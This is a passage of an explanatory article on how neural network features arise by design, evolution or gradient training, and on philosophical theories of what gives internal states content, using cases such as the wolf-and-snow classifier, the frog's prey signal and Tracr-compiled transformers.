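# How Neural Network Features Form and Acquire Meaning: Design, Evolutionary Search and Gradient Training

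## Features, training and the question of meaning

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) into another (such as a score for each animal the photograph might show). It does this through many simple units, some of which respond to things people have names for, such as a curve, a wheel or a dog's head. Researchers call these internal responses features. A person can design a feature by hand, an evolutionary search can find it, or a training procedure called gradient descent can build it in small steps. Philosophers also ask whether a unit that responds to wheels is in any sense about wheels, or whether its activity is merely correlated with their presence.

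### Units, layers and directions

A unit does a small sum. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. One common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. Units stand in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. In the usual notation, which *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) follows, a whole layer's work fits on one line:

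$$a^{(l)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $a^{(l)}$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights, $b^{(l)}$ contains the biases, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Layer 0 is the input and the last layer is the output. Without $\sigma$, the network would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had.

Suppose a network receives two numbers per photograph, the average brightness of the top half and of the bottom half, each from 0 to 1. One of its units has weights −1 and 2 and a bias of −0.5. For a dark sky over pale ground (0.2, 0.9), the unit's activation is −0.2 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.1. If the photograph is upside down (0.9, 0.2), the total is −0.9 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −1.0, which ReLU changes to 0. The unit responds to pale ground under a dark sky. That response is a feature, which is a property of the network's internal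 activity that varies with something in the input or the task.

Real networks have units of this kind. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, and found units that each respond to curves at a particular angle, with a radius of about 60 pixels. As a photograph rotates, one unit's response gradually fades while its neighbour's grows. Deeper in the network, they found a unit that responds to dog heads seen from any side, and another that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, although cats and cars have nothing obvious in common.

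So a feature can depend on more than one unit. For example, units A and B might give 3 and 1 for one photograph with a wheel and 5 and 3 for another, but 3 and 3, then 5 and 5, for two photographs without a wheel. Unit A alone can't distinguish the two cases, because it gives 3 and 5 in both, and a 3 on unit B could mean a wheel or no wheel. But A minus B is 2 whenever there is a wheel and 0 whenever there is none. Each pair of activations is a point on a plane, and the feature is how far the point lies along the direction (1, −1). A unit in the next layer with weights 1 and −1 would compute this difference.

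*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the features of language models (networks trained to predict the next piece of a text) in the same way. A layer's activations mark a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units, and the strength of a feature is the point's projection onto that feature's direction. Such a space has room for many directions that are nearly at right angles, so a layer can hold more features than it has units. Researchers call this superposition. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, activating one feature slightly activates others.

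"Features are directions" is a good working rule with known exceptions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The word "feature" also has several meanings. Some researchers use it for something in the input, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that it is also used for directions, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit inside the network. An observer's first guess about what a feature represents can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues describe work on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes, small models that read a property off the activations, identified stones as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours".

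### Three routes to a feature

The simplest way to form features is by design, where a person chooses the weights. Olah and colleagues did this for curve detectors. They worked out from the trained weights how the units detect curves, then set all the weights of a new copy by hand. The copy behaved much like the original.

Gradient training starts from a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the target. If the output for "wolf" is 0.7 on a photograph of a wolf and the target is 1, a squared-error loss is 0.3² = 0.09. At an output of 0.9, it would be 0.01. The goal of training is to reduce the average loss over many examples. Ordinarily, the loss depends only on the outputs and has no term for features inside the network, such as those for curves or wheels.

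Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.002, the slope for that weight is 0.2, and the procedure lowers the weight by a small multiple of 0.2. Backpropagation computes the slopes for all the weights together. Internal features form as a by-product of lowering the loss. On Beckmann and Queloz's account, a language model comes to separate the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge because the distinction improves its predictions, and it would not form a distinction that never improved them.

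Evolutionary search makes random changes to networks, without using gradients, and keeps the networks that score better or that a person prefers. On the website Picbreeder, visitors chose among images that small networks had generated, and the networks that produced the chosen images became the parents of the next batch. Picbreeder's underlying algorithm, NEAT, could add units and connections as the networks evolved.

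Three questions apply to a feature from any of these sources: how it arose, whether it represents anything, and whether the network uses it. Answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others. The hand-set curve detector and the trained one do nearly the same thing but have entirely different histories, and a unit can track something reliably even if nothing later in the network uses it.

### Wolves and snow

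Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a bad classifier. They picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They fed the photographs through an early part of Google's Inception network and trained a logistic regression on the activations. A logistic regression is a weighted sum followed by a squashing function, so in effect they trained a single unit on top of an existing network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "Wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "Husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

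What is this unit about? Its record looks quite different under two readings.

| Photograph | Output | If the unit is about wolves | If the unit is about snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, snow | "Wolf" | Right | Right |
| Husky, snow | "Wolf" | False alarm | Right |
| Wolf, no snow | "Husky" | Miss | Right |
| Husky, no snow | "Husky" | Right | Right |

In the 20 training photographs, wolves and snow always appeared together, so correlations measured there could not show whether the unit detected wolves or snow. In the later photographs the two no longer coincide, and the unit's output correlates better with snow. Based on that correlation alone, one could call it a snow unit that never errs and attribute the mistake to whoever labelled its output "Wolf".

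But snow is not the best fit under this rule. The unit also fires for pale backgrounds without snow, so "light patch at the bottom" fits better. The best fit is the exact set of photographs that make the unit fire, whatever they have in common. If that set is what the unit stands for, its firing can never count as an error, because every apparent mistake is part of its meaning. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this difficulty with what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a horse in bad light sets off the same internal state as a dog, why is the state about dogs, and not about dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light? Correlation alone gives no reason to count the horse as an error.

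The wolf reading also has some support. The training labels were "wolf" and "husky", so one can say that the unit's function was to detect wolves and that it did this badly. But a unit that responded only to snow would have had the same low loss on all 20 photographs, so the training signal did not favour wolves over snow. The wolf reading then has to rest on the intentions of the people who built the unit, and they intended it to go wrong. Perhaps the unit represents neither wolves nor snow. In that case, it just varies with light at the bottom of a picture, much as a pulse varies with excitement, and "wolf unit" and "snow unit" are only convenient names.

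The problem would not have been obvious in ordinary use. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, and only 12 students mentioned snow or background as a possible cue. After the students saw pictures marking the image regions that mattered most to each prediction, 25 did. Those pictures are weaker evidence than they look, because of how they were made. The method hides a region and records how the output changes, but *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that it hid each region by filling it with the region's own average colour. A region of snow filled this way is off-white and still resembles snow. The case for the snow reading therefore depends on the 60 further photographs.

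Such units also form in classifiers that were not made deliberately bad. For *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) took a network trained to resist small tampering with its inputs and selected the five units that contributed most to each of 232 image classes. They showed online workers the photographs that activated each unit most strongly. For 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs, most workers judged that the unit responded to the background or to a separate object.

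Newer systems that combine images and text have the same weakness, at least in their behaviour. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's recognition of an object depends on cues that usually appear with it, such as a street around a fire hydrant. Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, recognised objects in one large photograph collection 96.9% of the time with the cue present and 86.4% without it. It reported objects that were not there in 6.8% of photographs with the cue and 0.3% of those without. These figures use the most misleading cue for each object, so a typical cue would have a smaller effect. Prompts telling the models which cues to distrust did not close the gap.

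### Two senses of "representation"

An engineer could see no puzzle in the wolf unit. In machine learning, a representation is any useful encoding of the data, and a good one "makes a subsequent learning task easier", according to a well-known textbook quoted in MIT's *Representation Learning* course notes. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe the loosest version of this usage, on which any quantity that varies with the data represents the data. On that usage, the unit represents wolves, snow and pale pixels all at once, and nobody has to choose between them. This works well for many purposes because it lets people compare how compact or easy to read different encodings are without first settling a philosophical dispute.

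Philosophers usually use "representation" to mean a state that can be right or wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, which is always true, from representation, which may not be. For example, a person who sees smoke from a stage machine and believes there is a fire is mistaken, but the smoke is not. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a pattern of activations represents a property only if it correlates with the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also requires much more than machine-learning practice does, including that a representation play a causal role in producing behaviour that reliably concerns the thing represented.

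Baker and colleagues use the case of people who see faces in electric outlets to show how a task makes error possible. Suppose a brain area responds to outlets exactly as it does to faces. Judged only by the information it carries, the area represents "face or outlet" and is always correct. Judged by a task, such as recognising other people, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. But whether a response counts as an error then depends on how one describes the task. Labelling a husky in the snow as a wolf is an error if the task is to tell wolves from huskies, but not if it is to match the labels on a particular set of 20 photographs. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that tie a state's content to the functions of the systems that produce or use it, in an attempt to set a standard that does not depend on the observer's choice of description.

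Whether the network uses a feature is easier to determine, because researchers can change the feature and observe the effect. Correlation is not enough here either, since, as Baker and colleagues note, a state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form and still go unused. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, studied CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures. For each of 50 classes, they took the ten internal features most strongly connected to that class and replaced their activations with average values. Mean accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22, but was 0.66 when they did the same to randomly chosen features, which indicates that CLIP was using the features they had picked.

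The way a network uses a feature does not settle what the feature represents, though. Singla and Feizi added noise to parts of photographs of drakes (male ducks) and tested a standard classifier on them. Noise in regions that workers had judged not to belong to the bird cut accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on the bird itself cut it by less than 5%. The classifier was using the surroundings to name the bird. What activates such a feature suggests that it represents the surroundings, but the way later layers use it gives a reason to say that it represents drakes and is often wrong.

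## What could give an internal state its content

The drake classifier has a feature that responds to a bird's surroundings, and later layers use that feature to identify the bird. Philosophers disagree about whether a state's content depends more on what causes it or on how the rest of the system uses it. Their examples are mostly animals, such as a frog that snaps at flies or a bird that has learned to avoid a foul-tasting butterfly, but their arguments also apply to a unit in a network.

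Most theories of content hold that it can't always come from an interpreter. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, grants that an English sentence means what it does because speakers understand it that way. But if every thought needed a further thought to interpret it, the explanation would never end, so some states must have content without being interpreted. The label "wolf" on a unit's output gets its meaning from the engineers who wrote it, so the label alone cannot show that the unit is about wolves.

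The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, last revised 2022) separates two questions a full theory has to answer: why a state represents anything at all, and why it represents one thing and not another. Most of the debate has been about the second question.

### Indication and the disjunction problem

Information is the natural place to start. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk carries information about the tree's fifth year whether or not anyone looks at it. The philosopher Fred Dretske called this relation indication, and his strict definition is that a state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if $C$ obtains and

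$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

as long as certain background conditions hold. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry repeats his example of a doorbell. If the bell rings only when a visitor presses the button, its ringing indicates that someone is at the door. If squirrels start pressing buttons too, the ringing no longer indicates a visitor, even when there is one. Some writers use a looser definition. For Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, $A$ indicates $B$ if $B$ is more probable given $A$ than it is otherwise.

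On either definition, a state usually indicates many things. If the wolf unit fired for every wolf in its training photographs and for no husky, P(wolf | firing) and P(snow | firing) were both 1 in those photographs, so it strictly indicated both wolves and snow. Strict indication also can't be wrong, because a unit that fires when there is no wolf has not indicated a wolf.

Explaining error only after settling what a state represents runs into Fodor's disjunction problem, which also arose for the wolf unit. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. If Joan sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat, she seems to be wrong. But because a small fox caused the state, the theory gives it the content "a cat or a small fox", which makes her right.

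One could count only the causes that operate under good conditions. For example, the number of rings in a stump matches the tree's age if the climate was normal, but droughts and fires can make the count wrong. Someone then has to decide which conditions are good. Martínez points out that if scientists decide, the result is a theory of what a brain state represents for scientists, when the aim was to learn what it represents for the animal.

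Teleosemantics takes the standard from functions instead. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and so explains why there are hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function. A damaged heart that can't pump still has that function, so people can call it defective. This standard is descriptive because it follows from what past hearts did, whether or not anyone thinks hearts ought to pump. If an internal state has the function of indicating wolves, it can likewise fail to do so and be in error.

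Processes other than natural selection may also give rise to such functions. Dretske and Papineau include learning, and the philosopher Justin Garson would include any process that retains some items over others, even if it doesn't copy them.

### Dretske: recruiting an indicator

Dretske's main example is a rat in a box with a light and a lever, where pressing the lever produces food only if the light is on. Before criticising his account, *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) sets it out as follows.

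1. Before training, the rat has some internal state C that occurs when the light is on. C indicates the light, but it has no influence on lever pressing.
2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food.
3. As this happens again, C gradually comes to cause the pressing movement, M. The rat's other internal states do not, because pressing pays only when the light is on and they don't indicate that.
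4. C now causes M because of what C indicates. Indicating the light has become C's function, and so C represents the light.

This history gives two explanations of why the rat pressed the lever. The first is that the light came on and produced C, which moved the paw. Dretske calls this the triggering cause. The second explains why C leads to pressing and not to some other movement. It does so because C indicated the light during training, which is a structuring cause. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes. Lockery and Stich describe a garage door that opens on warm days because someone has wired a thermostat to its motor. The temperature explains why the door opened this afternoon. Explaining why a thermostat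 opens a door at all requires knowing the owner's purpose, which might be to cool the house or let the dog out.

The distinction matters because Dretske wanted beliefs to explain behaviour. Suppose Fred walks to the kitchen because he thinks there is beer in the fridge. Nerve impulses move his legs, and a complete account of those impulses seems to explain the movement without mentioning the belief. Dretske replies that the impulses explain the movement, while what Fred's internal state indicates explains why that state has this effect on his legs. Many critics thought this answered the wrong question. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), they wanted to know how content contributes to each particular movement, but Dretske had explained only why a type of state causes a type of movement.

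There is some evidence that nervous systems recruit indicators. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, a touch on the siphon (a fleshy spout) makes the animal withdraw its gill. The siphon has more than 20 sensory neurons, and each can be considered an indicator of touch in one region. When experimenters paired activity in one of these neurons with a shock to the tail, that neuron's effect on the gill grew, but an unpaired neuron's did not. The connections already existed, and learning only made one of them stronger. Lockery and Stich argue that this is enough for Dretske's account, because it requires only that a connection grow stronger because of what the neuron indicates. Their point is useful for artificial networks, where training also adjusts the strengths of existing connections.

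### Stich's butterflies

Stich's main objection is that an internal state's function leaves too many possibilities for its content. Monarch butterflies store a noxious substance from the milkweed they feed on, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs, and Stich assumes they are harmless. David Ritland and Lincoln Brower reported feeding experiments in 1991 showing that birds find viceroys distasteful too, but the argument needs only a harmless lookalike. Suppose a bird has eaten several monarchs, including one without the noxious substance, and a viceroy or two. An internal state C now makes it avoid anything that looks like them. Stich's objection is that C's function doesn't settle whether it represents monarchs, noxious monarchs, or monarchs and viceroys alike.

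By Dretske's rule, an internal state C represents whatever it indicated that explains the learning. Only the noxious monarchs punished the bird, so C should represent noxious monarchs. Lockery and Stich apply the same rule to a rat whose lever pressing produces food only some of the time when the light is on. C would then represent only the flashes that went with food, although the rat has surely learned about the light. If C instead represents everything that looks the same to the animal, it also covers viceroys, so a bird that avoids a viceroy makes no mistake.

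Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, shows that the same difficulty arises with a laboratory rat. In a typical laboratory box, one switch turns on the light and also closes a second switch, which connects the lever to the food dispenser. The rat's state C then indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed and that pressing the lever will produce food. Stich could see why C's function was not to indicate that the power grid was working, but he found no way to choose among the other conditions. He also imagined a species of bird whose range has many viceroys at one end and none at the other. Somewhere along that range, the birds' C should stop indicating "monarch or viceroy" and indicate just "monarch", but no particular place is the right one for the change.

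Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, traces the problem to the two definitions of indication. If the internal state C must be perfectly correlated with its content during learning, the content is fairly definite, but the learner can't make mistakes until learning is over, and real animals make many before then. If a weaker correlation is enough, a bird's feeding state might indicate houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks, all to different degrees, and reward depends to some extent on each of them. Dretske recognized the problem, writing in a passage Buckner quotes that without a definite function, one can "always exonerate" a system of error by changing what it is supposed to indicate.

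Dretske raised a related problem using ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets draw the bacteria towards magnetic north and therefore downwards, into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, where they die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if their function is to indicate local magnetic north. The same choice between a distant cause and a nearer one arises in any image network, where a feature that responds to photographs of snow could represent either snow or an array of pale pixels.

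Dretske's solution was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, there is no fixed list of nearer signals that its state could stand for instead. The philosopher Barry Loewer replied that the animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is eventually complete. The requirement also seems to imply that innate perceptual states can't represent distant things, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

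The account still has some use despite Stich's criticism. Lockery and Stich agree that a full description of a bird's wiring would not explain why it avoids viceroys while another bird of the same species eats them. The explanation has to mention what each bird has eaten.

### The frog: food, or something small, dark and moving

Ruth Millikan, another founder of teleosemantics, starts from the users of a representation. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The first beaver is the signal's producer and the others are its consumers. Inside an animal, a sensory system can be the producer and a motor system the consumer. Papineau, who holds a similar view, states the idea generally. Suppose a consumer has the function of achieving an end E, and it responds to a state R with behaviour B. Then R represents the condition that ensures B will lead to E.

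Papineau's example is the vervet monkey, which has separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up, which is useful if there is an eagle. So the call means "eagle", and would even if passing clouds and aeroplanes caused most of the calls. Papineau explains that such a system could evolve because a monkey loses little by looking up needlessly but may die if it misses an eagle. A thing may rarely perform its function, as with sperm, nearly all of which die without fertilising an egg. On this theory a state can be wrong most of the time without changing its meaning, which no theory based on correlation alone would allow.

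Millikan adds that representations come in families. The direction and length of a honeybee's waggle dance vary with the direction and distance of nectar, and other bees vary their flights to match. She finds the rule that links dances to places by asking what match between dance and nectar explains the past successes that kept bees following dances.

A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small, dark and moving passes, and the frog shoots out its tongue. According to Millikan, the signal means that there is frog food at that place and time. The prey-catching system exists because it fed the frog's ancestors, which it did only when what they caught was food.

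Karen Neander gives a different answer, based on the system that produces the state: a sensory state represents what the sensory system was selected to respond to. A frog's eye and brain respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. The signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is present. Neander adds a second condition to exclude nearer causes, such as the light that reaches the retina. Frogs evolved to respond to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round, so the signal represents the object.

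The two contents, together with a third that some philosophers prefer, give different verdicts on the same snap of the tongue.

| What the frog snaps at | "Frog food" (Millikan) | "Small, dark, moving thing" (Neander) | "Fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small, dark, edible beetle flying past | Correct | Correct | Error |
| A small, dark pellet rolling past | Error | Correct | Error |
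| An experimenter's hand, after damage to the frog's thalamus | Error | Error | Error |

Fewer cases count as errors on Neander's account, but the last row shows that some still do. Frogs with a damaged thalamus, a relay area in the brain, attack hands and even their own limbs. Neander also argues that the contents she proposes are the ones vision science needs. Standard theories of vision hold that the brain represents visible surface features first, and deeper properties such as being edible only afterwards.

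The philosopher Paul Pietroski illustrates a problem with Millikan's approach using an imaginary species, the kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. Millikan's theory implies that the state means something like "no snorf here" and that no state of a kimu represents red. But if somebody plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk towards it. Millikan accepts what her theory implies. She replies that a state need not represent what causes it, because otherwise a tortoise, which cannot see that something is nutritious, could never represent it as food. The wolf unit resembles the kimu's brain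 state, because pale ground activates it but training rewarded it for indicating wolves.

Critics also say that Millikan's contents are too specific. An infected fly would not have helped a frog, nor would a healthy fly with a crow nearby, so her theory seems to imply that the frog's signal means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the frog's visual system would need some sensitivity to signs of infection or crows before it could have the function of producing so specific a signal. This answer makes content depend partly on the system that produces the signal, although her theory is known for emphasizing the systems that use it.

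Neander's theory also has trouble with thoughts about the future, because it relies on causes and tomorrow can't have caused anyone's thought about it. She offers the theory only for perception, which leaves open how other contents derive from perceptual ones. Even some perceptual cases are awkward for it, such as visual cues that are statistically related to an object's distance but not caused by it.

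### How much indeterminacy remains

Fodor thought that the example of the frog refutes the whole approach. Suppose that the flies in the frog's pond are exactly the small, dark, moving things there. Then snapping at small, dark, moving things helped the frog just as much as snapping at flies did, so history gives no reason to prefer one description over the other.

The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts always thump when they pump, but only the pumping contributed to survival, so a perfect correlation between two properties does not make them equally relevant. This reply works for hearts but less well for frogs. Frogs got food by detecting dark moving specks, so both detecting the specks and swallowing the food contributed to survival. Neander gives a similar example of an antelope population with an altered form of haemoglobin. It increased their oxygen uptake, which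 let them live on higher ground. They found richer pasture there, which improved their health and their chances of reproducing. Every step helped to spread the trait, so every step has some claim to be its function.

Millikan and Neander each have a rule that gives the frog's signal a definite content by picking one link from such a chain. Their rules pick different links, and the frog's history alone doesn't determine which rule to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other positions. Nicholas Agar combines the properties, so that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Karl Bergman accepts that the signal has no fully definite content. He compares this to ordinary vagueness and thinks the problem need not extend to human beliefs. This view seems reasonable for the frog, since nothing in its behaviour depends on the difference. It would be harder to accept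 for a network if people wanted to know whether the network had made a mistake.

### Shea: explaining success

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, doesn't divide a system into producer and consumer. A highly interconnected brain may have no clear boundary between the two, and in a layered network one could draw the boundary after any layer. He starts instead with the outcomes a system produces. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes only just does. The outcome must also have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by persistence, where producing the outcome has helped the organism itself to survive. Shea calls an outcome that is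 both robust and stabilised a task function. He also accepts functions that come from a designer.

A task function alone does not give any particular state a content. The state must also have a relation to the world that the system can exploit and that helps explain how the system succeeds. Correlation is one such relation. Suppose a robot returns to its charger by using an internal state that correlates with its distance from the charger. The state also correlates with the temperature of the battery, because long trips warm it, and with the number of times the wheels have turned. The correlation with temperature does not help explain the robot's return, and the correlation with wheel turns helps only because wheel turns track distance. For Shea, the state's content comes from the correlation that explains success without depending on another correlation, which here is the correlation with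 distance.

The other relation is structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among things in the world. On a good road map, towns that are far apart on the paper are far apart on the ground, so a traveller can use the map to compare routes. Shea's leading case is the rat's hippocampus, a brain area with cells that are active when the rat is in particular places. In a simplified version, cells A, B and C are each active in a different place. A is linked to B and B to C, but A and C are not directly linked. If the links match the paths between the places, activity that spreads from A through B to C traces a route the rat could walk, information that no single cell's correlation with its place provides.

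Correspondences are easy to find, though. Three coins on a table will match the layout of some three towns. Shea therefore counts a correspondence only if the system uses it and this use helps explain how the system performs its task. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which matches the order of the days. On Shea's account, the circle represents that order only if the model uses it to get answers right.

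Some critics think that too many systems meet this theory's conditions, and others doubt that talk of content adds much to the explanation of behaviour. The theory closely resembles Millikan's and Papineau's, so it may also share their problem of assigning overly specific contents.

### Swampman

All these theories make content depend on the past, apart from what Shea allows for design. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a case that makes this look strange, in which particles collide by accident and form an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Nobody designed Swampman, and he has no ancestors. He talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But if functions come from a history of selection, Swampman's eyes and brain have no functions, and he has no beliefs about anything. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) calls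 Swampman the "scariest threat by far" to historical theories.

Suppose, similarly, that a random number generator happens to produce exactly the weights of a trained image classifier. Every experiment on the two networks would give the same result, but under a strictly historical theory only the trained network's features would have content. An ordinary copy of the weights is different because it results from the original's training, which is also why Davidson's story excludes copying.

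Some defenders of historical theories try to weaken the intuition that Swampman has thoughts. Dretske imagines a storm in a junkyard that assembles a perfect replica of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its fuel gauge doesn't move. The gauge isn't broken, because nobody designed it to do anything and so there is nothing it fails to do. Perhaps people who attribute thoughts to Swampman make the same mistake as someone who calls the gauge broken. Millikan and Neander compare their theories to the discovery that water is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had another composition would not be water, even if it was natural to call it that. In the same way, Swampman's states could look like beliefs without being beliefs. Papineau instead treats teleosemantics as a claim about what representation is in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman with real beliefs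 would not refute it. Critics reply that a theory of what representation consists in should also cover merely possible cases.

The problem is less serious on Shea's view. Swampman would start with no task functions, but he could begin to acquire them at once, as his behaviour kept him alive and as he learned from its results.

Other philosophers have tried to remove history altogether. Bence Nanay, for example, proposes that a state that guides action represents something if carrying information about it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Hundertmark objects that what would contribute depends on which conditions we assume. Suppose a toad has injured its tongue and can no longer catch prey. Information about prey would not help the toad in its current state, so its prey signal would have lost its content because of a mouth injury. The signal keeps its content if we assume standard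 conditions instead, but then we have to say what makes conditions standard. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is that they are the conditions under which selection took place, which makes content depend on history again.

### Buckner: content from future correction

On Buckner's forward-looking theory, a representation's content depends on how a system would improve the representation when it leads the system to expect the wrong thing. The system predicts what it will perceive, compares the prediction with what happens, and revises itself if the two differ. The representation's content is whatever this process "reliably tends to put it in better informational contact with over time".

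In Stich's example, the bird's state C occurs when it sees a harmless viceroy, and it expects a foul taste. Suppose hunger makes it eat the viceroy anyway and the taste is fine. If the bird can use this surprise to look more closely at butterflies, and over time learns to tell viceroys from monarchs, then C was coming to track the foul-tasting kind, and its earlier response to viceroys was an error. We would have much less reason to say this of a bird that could never make such a correction. The bird's capacity to detect its own mistakes plays the role that past selection plays in Dretske's account.

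Buckner suggests that there may be several tiers of content, not all of them forward-looking. Natural selection could give a simple kind of content to fixed responses like the frog's, and basic conditioning could give another to the states Dretske described. Forward-looking content would belong to more flexible learners, and language and social life might add a further tier. Buckner assigns forward-looking content to whole animals, not to separate parts of their brains, so one can't simply apply the idea to a single unit.

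Because the theory depends on what is likely to happen, a system's present behaviour may be poor evidence for its contents. A learner might improve in different directions in different environments. Buckner refers to the "likeliest stable future", so applying the theory requires judging which future that is.

### What to find out about a network

The wolf classifier fits Dretske's theory unusually well because its training left the Inception network's features unchanged and adjusted only how strongly each one drove the output. To apply the theory, we would find out which features gained influence and what they indicated during training. The training record would show that they indicated wolves and snow equally well, so we would still need a reason to say that only one of these facts explains why they gained influence.

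For Neander, the content of the features depends on what they could respond to during training. A researcher could test this by changing the background while keeping the animal the same, then changing the animal while keeping the background the same. If the features respond only to changes in the background, their content can't be "wolf", whatever the labels were. The results from the 60 further photographs already suggest that the features respond to the background.

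Millikan's theory requires identifying the state's consumer, what it does with the state, and what must be true for it to succeed. In the wolf classifier, a "Wolf" output succeeded in training when it matched the label, and the label depended on the animal. This favours "wolf" as the state's content, which implies many false alarms. Shea would also ask how wide a range of photographs the network classifies correctly, and whether the state's correlation with snow explains the network's successes directly or only because snow appeared with wolves.

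All four of these theories need either training or a designer to give internal states their functions. Researchers have an advantage over biologists here because they can train a network again and change what it learns from, provided they have kept the data and settings, while nobody can rerun the evolution of the frog's visual system.

On Buckner's theory, the informative experiment is to continue training the classifier. It would make errors on photographs of wolves on grass, and one could see whether correcting them moved it towards detecting wolves. The original 20 photographs would produce few errors to correct. If the classifier's weights are fixed and nobody intends to train it again, it has no process of correction of its own, so on this theory its features may have no forward-looking content.

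## Features put in by design

The people who built the wolf classifier shaped its final unit only by picking 20 photographs and their labels. Designers can control much more, up to every weight, as with the hand-set curve detector. Others fix part of a network's structure or add a loss term that specifies the feature they want. Less direct design leaves more room for training to produce features that the designer did not intend.

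### Compiling a program into weights

Setting weights by hand is slow, so researchers have written compilers that do it. These compilers usually produce weights for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer reads from these lists and adds to them. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately.

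In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published RASP, a small programming language whose operations roughly match these two kinds of layer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, then presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x":

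```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line gives 1 for every "x" and 0 for anything else. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages `is_x` over the selected positions.

Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. In the compiled model, the residual stream has 14 numbers per token. Twelve hold the input, including the token's identity and position, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. For the input "x a c x", the model works as follows.

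1. The first attention layer does nothing. It is there only because this type of transformer has to start with one.
2. The first MLP layer acts as a lookup table. It writes 1 into `is_x` at both x's.
3. The second attention layer gives a score $s_{ij}$ of 1 if position $j$ is at or before position $i$, and 0 if it comes later. It multiplies the scores by 100 and converts them to weights that add up to 1:

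$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{100\,s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{100\,s_{ik}}}$$

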